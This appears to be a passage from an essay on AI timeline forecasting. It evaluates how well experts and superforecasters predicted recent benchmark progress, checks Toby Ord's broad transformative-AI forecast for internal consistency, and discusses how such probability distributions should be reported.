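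The size of this apparent five-year error is uncertain because, as a reader pointed out, the set contained only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2 added just two to what AIs could already solve collectively. With 15 problems, a score of 33 percent has a standard error of about 12 points from chance alone. The panel's forecast was too slow, but there are too few problems here to measure by how much.

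The spring survey of 2026 had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents to predict the length of the longest tasks that an AI would complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. At the start of the survey, the best AI could complete tasks of 1.5 hours at that success rate. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

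Older forecasts by experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their 2022 forecasts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. The two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not too cautious about technology in general.

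#### A more successful group

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyzes a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030. Forecasters with shorter timelines predicted results on several benchmarks more accurately.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
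| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group's forecasts were close on two benchmarks, but it expected slower progress than occurred on two others and faster progress on one. It greatly underestimated revenue and greatly overestimated public concern. These results do not support the claim that everybody underestimates AI.

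In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions by several groups, including his own, with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and only the leaders of AI companies generally overestimated it. Three of his own five forecasts fell within his intervals, and the other two were much too slow. If these were 80 percent intervals, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five about a quarter of the time, so the direction of the misses is more informative than their number. Todd had expected AIs to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and they had reached 94 percent by September.

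*AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, which they later raised to 75 percent. The original 65 percent was an average over categories of predictions. Individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, so even the grade for a single year depends on how one aggregates the predictions. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of through 2027.

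#### What this implies for timelines

If the panel's experts underestimate progress on questions that resolve quickly, their median of 2050 for AGI is probably too late. This is an error in μ, so correcting it requires moving the distribution earlier, not only widening it.

It is much less clear how far to move it, because the misses had a common cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was uncertain whether the faster trend since 2024 would continue, and his forecasts were often halfway between the fast and slow trends. When the fast trend continued, many questions resolved early at once, so ten such misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

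Forecasters with long timelines may also expect fast progress on benchmarks but doubt that benchmarks are good evidence about real work. In the survey that Epoch AI analyzed, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 and people who expected them later made about equally accurate predictions for 2025. A good score on short-term questions is therefore little help in choosing between the two groups' timelines. Fast benchmark progress would still count against a long timeline that depends on slow progress.

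The panel's longer-term forecasts may already have failed in mathematics. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert gave AI a 60 percent chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Todd writes that an AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take years.

### Consistency checks

Some errors in a forecast can be found before the outcome is known. The philosopher Toby Ord's 2026 essay "Broad Timelines" gives his forecast for transformative AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, his 80 percent interval runs from 3 to 100 years, and he puts the chance of transformative AI arriving within the next five years at about 1 in 5. His figures are a good example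 because he drew the curve by hand instead of deriving it from a formula.

A forecast should put no probability on the past, so the cumulative probability F should be zero on the day of the forecast. Ord's 10th percentile is three years after that day, so nothing suggests a problem. Curves with a shift, or with a start date years before the forecast, often fail this check.

*Implied yearly chances.* Check whether the average hazard rate in each period is believable.

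| Years from early 2026 | Probability of arrival | Average chance per year, if it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 10% | 3.5% |
| 4–5 | 10% | 5.7% |
| 6–12 | 30% | 6.5% |
| 13–100 | 40% | 1.8% |
| Later or never | 10% | – |

Ord should check whether he believes the last figure. It implies that if transformative AI has not arrived by 2038, the chance per year will average less than 2 percent over the following 88 years. That makes sense if not having it by then would mean that current methods had stalled. Someone who expects steady progress would want a shorter tail.

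*The chance of "never".* Ord's 90th percentile is 100 years away, so he cannot give "never" more than a 10 percent chance. If he thinks the chance is 15 percent, his interval has no finite upper end.

*Agreement between range and median.* A lognormal fitted to Ord's interval of 3 to 100 years has a median of 17 years, the geometric mean of the endpoints, but his median of 2038 is only 12 years away. The fitted curve would put 39 percent before 2038 instead of 50. It would put 18 percent in the next five years, close to his 1 in 5, so the mismatch is mostly in the middle of the distribution. Fitting Ord's forecast requires a curve with a third parameter or a separate branch for a long stall.

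*Agreement between answers.* The spring 2026 panel fails this check. Its median expert expected an 80 percent time horizon of 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and gave even odds of reaching 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes 1.2 doublings. If the horizon reaches 8 hours in mid-2030, each doubling takes nearly three years, compared with about seven months historically. The two medians may come from different people, and some experts may have expected a sharp slowdown. But anyone who gave both answers should explain the slowdown or change one of the answers.

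### Ord's case for a range

Ord's essay also discusses how to report such a distribution, with Kokotajlo as the main example. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines. His forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27 percent chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030, and the 80 percent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

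No single year summarizes this distribution. The peak is the curve's only visible feature, but Kokotajlo thought it unlikely that the milestone would arrive by then. The median was four years away, and Ord thinks most people would take "4 years" to mean between three and five, a range that held only about a quarter of the probability. He suggests that a policy maker who understood the graph would conclude that the milestone could arrive next year or six presidential terms from now, with a 1 in 5 chance that it falls outside that range.

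Ord divides the same forecast by presidential term, which gives 28 percent to the current term, 35 percent to the next, 13 percent to the one after that and 24 percent to all later ones. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore nearly two thirds of the probability.

Ord argues that nearly everyone should hold a broad distribution. Informed people disagree, and a narrow forecast implies that those who disagree have almost no chance of seeing the matter more clearly. Many of these people also hold broad distributions. But a broad distribution does not justify picking a convenient year from it. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. In a later interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord kept his median of 2038 but could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

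One reader objected that Ord's milestone is too vague, because people could argue for years about whether an AI is able to take over the world. Ord agreed that it was vague but thought a precise substitute would be less useful, since a planner would then have to forecast how the substitute relates to the events that matter. People can use a vague milestone to plan a career, but nobody can score a forecast of it, so a forecaster who wants to be scored should forecast a precise milestone as well.

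#### Greenblatt's reply

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Ord's essay but thought that most people should still focus on short timelines. He gave full automation of AI research a 25 percent chance within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. A lognormal distribution through these points has an 80 percent interval of 1.3 to 19 years, so his disagreement with Ord is not about how broad the distribution should be.

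Greenblatt argues that effort does the most good when aimed at an early arrival of AI. Early arrival is riskier, he argues, and work aimed at it is easier to target because less will have changed. Such work also usually remains useful if AI takes longer, whereas work aimed at a later arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. The objection he takes most seriously is that much of the work should go into making a good future better, which has more leverage when timelines are long.

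Ord accepts that governments and academics should hedge more against an early arrival, but he thinks people already working on AI risk may hedge too much and undervalue projects that need five years or more. By his forecast, a book that takes five years has a 1 in 5 chance of coming out too late, so it keeps 80 percent of its expected value.

If the milestone has a 20 percent chance of arriving in the first five years, work aimed at that case has to do four times as much good as work aimed at later arrival to have the same expected value. At 50 percent, as with Greenblatt's milestone, their expected values are equal when they do equal good. Forecasters should not adjust their published probabilities for how much good work could do in each case, because readers with different jobs will need to weight the same dates differently.

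### Naming a scenario after its most likely year

The title *AI 2027* reduces a probability distribution to a single year. Kokotajlo's median had already moved past 2027 by publication, but Lifland says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to it.

A commenter on Ord's essay found the choice of 2027 slightly disingenuous. The lead authors' medians were 2028 and 2031, so the commenter would have chosen 2029 or 2030, and feared that people would dismiss the authors as always wrong once 2027 had passed. One of the scenario's authors replied that a most likely year is fine if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. Another reader compared the choice to a step-by-step project plan, which may come to four months even though the planner expects six,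 because it leaves out delays that are individually unlikely.

The choice was acceptable by the author's rule. The scenario's date of March 2027 was near the 19th percentile of Lifland's own April 2025 forecast for the superhuman coder, if that forecast was roughly lognormal. A scenario also needs a specific date, and an early one can show why preparation is urgent.

As Lifland himself notes, a story that takes the most likely option at every step is too uneventful. If a dramatic event has a 3 percent chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome for any single month is that it doesn't happen, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52 percent. For the same reason, such a story leaves out the delays that make the median later than the mode.

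The authors' openness also did not prevent the misunderstanding. Ord notes that many media outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction, and he expects some people to treat the passing of 2027 as a refutation. A subtitle giving the probability of arrival by the end of 2027 would have been an easy precaution.

### What to publish

Adamczewski recommends giving two points from the distribution instead of the median. He summarizes the 2023 survey of AI researchers as saying that full automation is unlikely (20 percent) to be feasible by 2048 but probably will be (80 percent) by 2103. Readers are less likely to mistake this for a prediction of a single year, and they see the probability alongside each date.

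He also offers an even shorter version, in which experts think automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". That wording omits the percentages, so it doesn't tell readers that there is a 40 percent chance of a date outside the range. Readers who mistook the range for an 80 percent interval would also think the forecast is narrower than it is.

For a general audience, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out an arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. One of his readers preferred giving the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, because American universities publish the range of their students' test scores in a similar way. Another reader doubted that most of his own friends would understand even those three numbers. Two points with their percentages are a good compromise for a headline, and a table or graph of F can follow for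 readers who want to do calculations.

A pooled forecast needs separate figures showing how much the experts disagree. In Adamczewski's analysis, the pooled probability of full automation by 2048 is 20 percent, but a quarter of the experts put it below 1 percent and another quarter above 60 percent. For 2103, the middle half of the experts' probabilities ranges from 25 to 100 percent. He therefore draws the range of individual curves as a shaded band around the pooled one, and he is much more confident that this is an improvement than about his choice of pooling rule. Without the band, readers cannot distinguish a group that agrees on 20 percent from one split between very high and very low probabilities.

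The report must also state the question that people answered. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives an example. The institute asked its panel to predict what share of panel members would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030. It then presented the predicted shares as the probabilities of the three scenarios. Predicted shares and probabilities can differ greatly. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 30 percent of colleagues to choose rapid, would appear to give rapid progress a 30 percent chance.

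When a forecast will inform a decision, Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how it would change under different policies or levels of investment, because an official cannot tell from a bare 20 percent whether any action would alter it. They would use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as dates to optimize around. This advice is sensible, but officials still need the probabilities to divide a budget between the scenarios.
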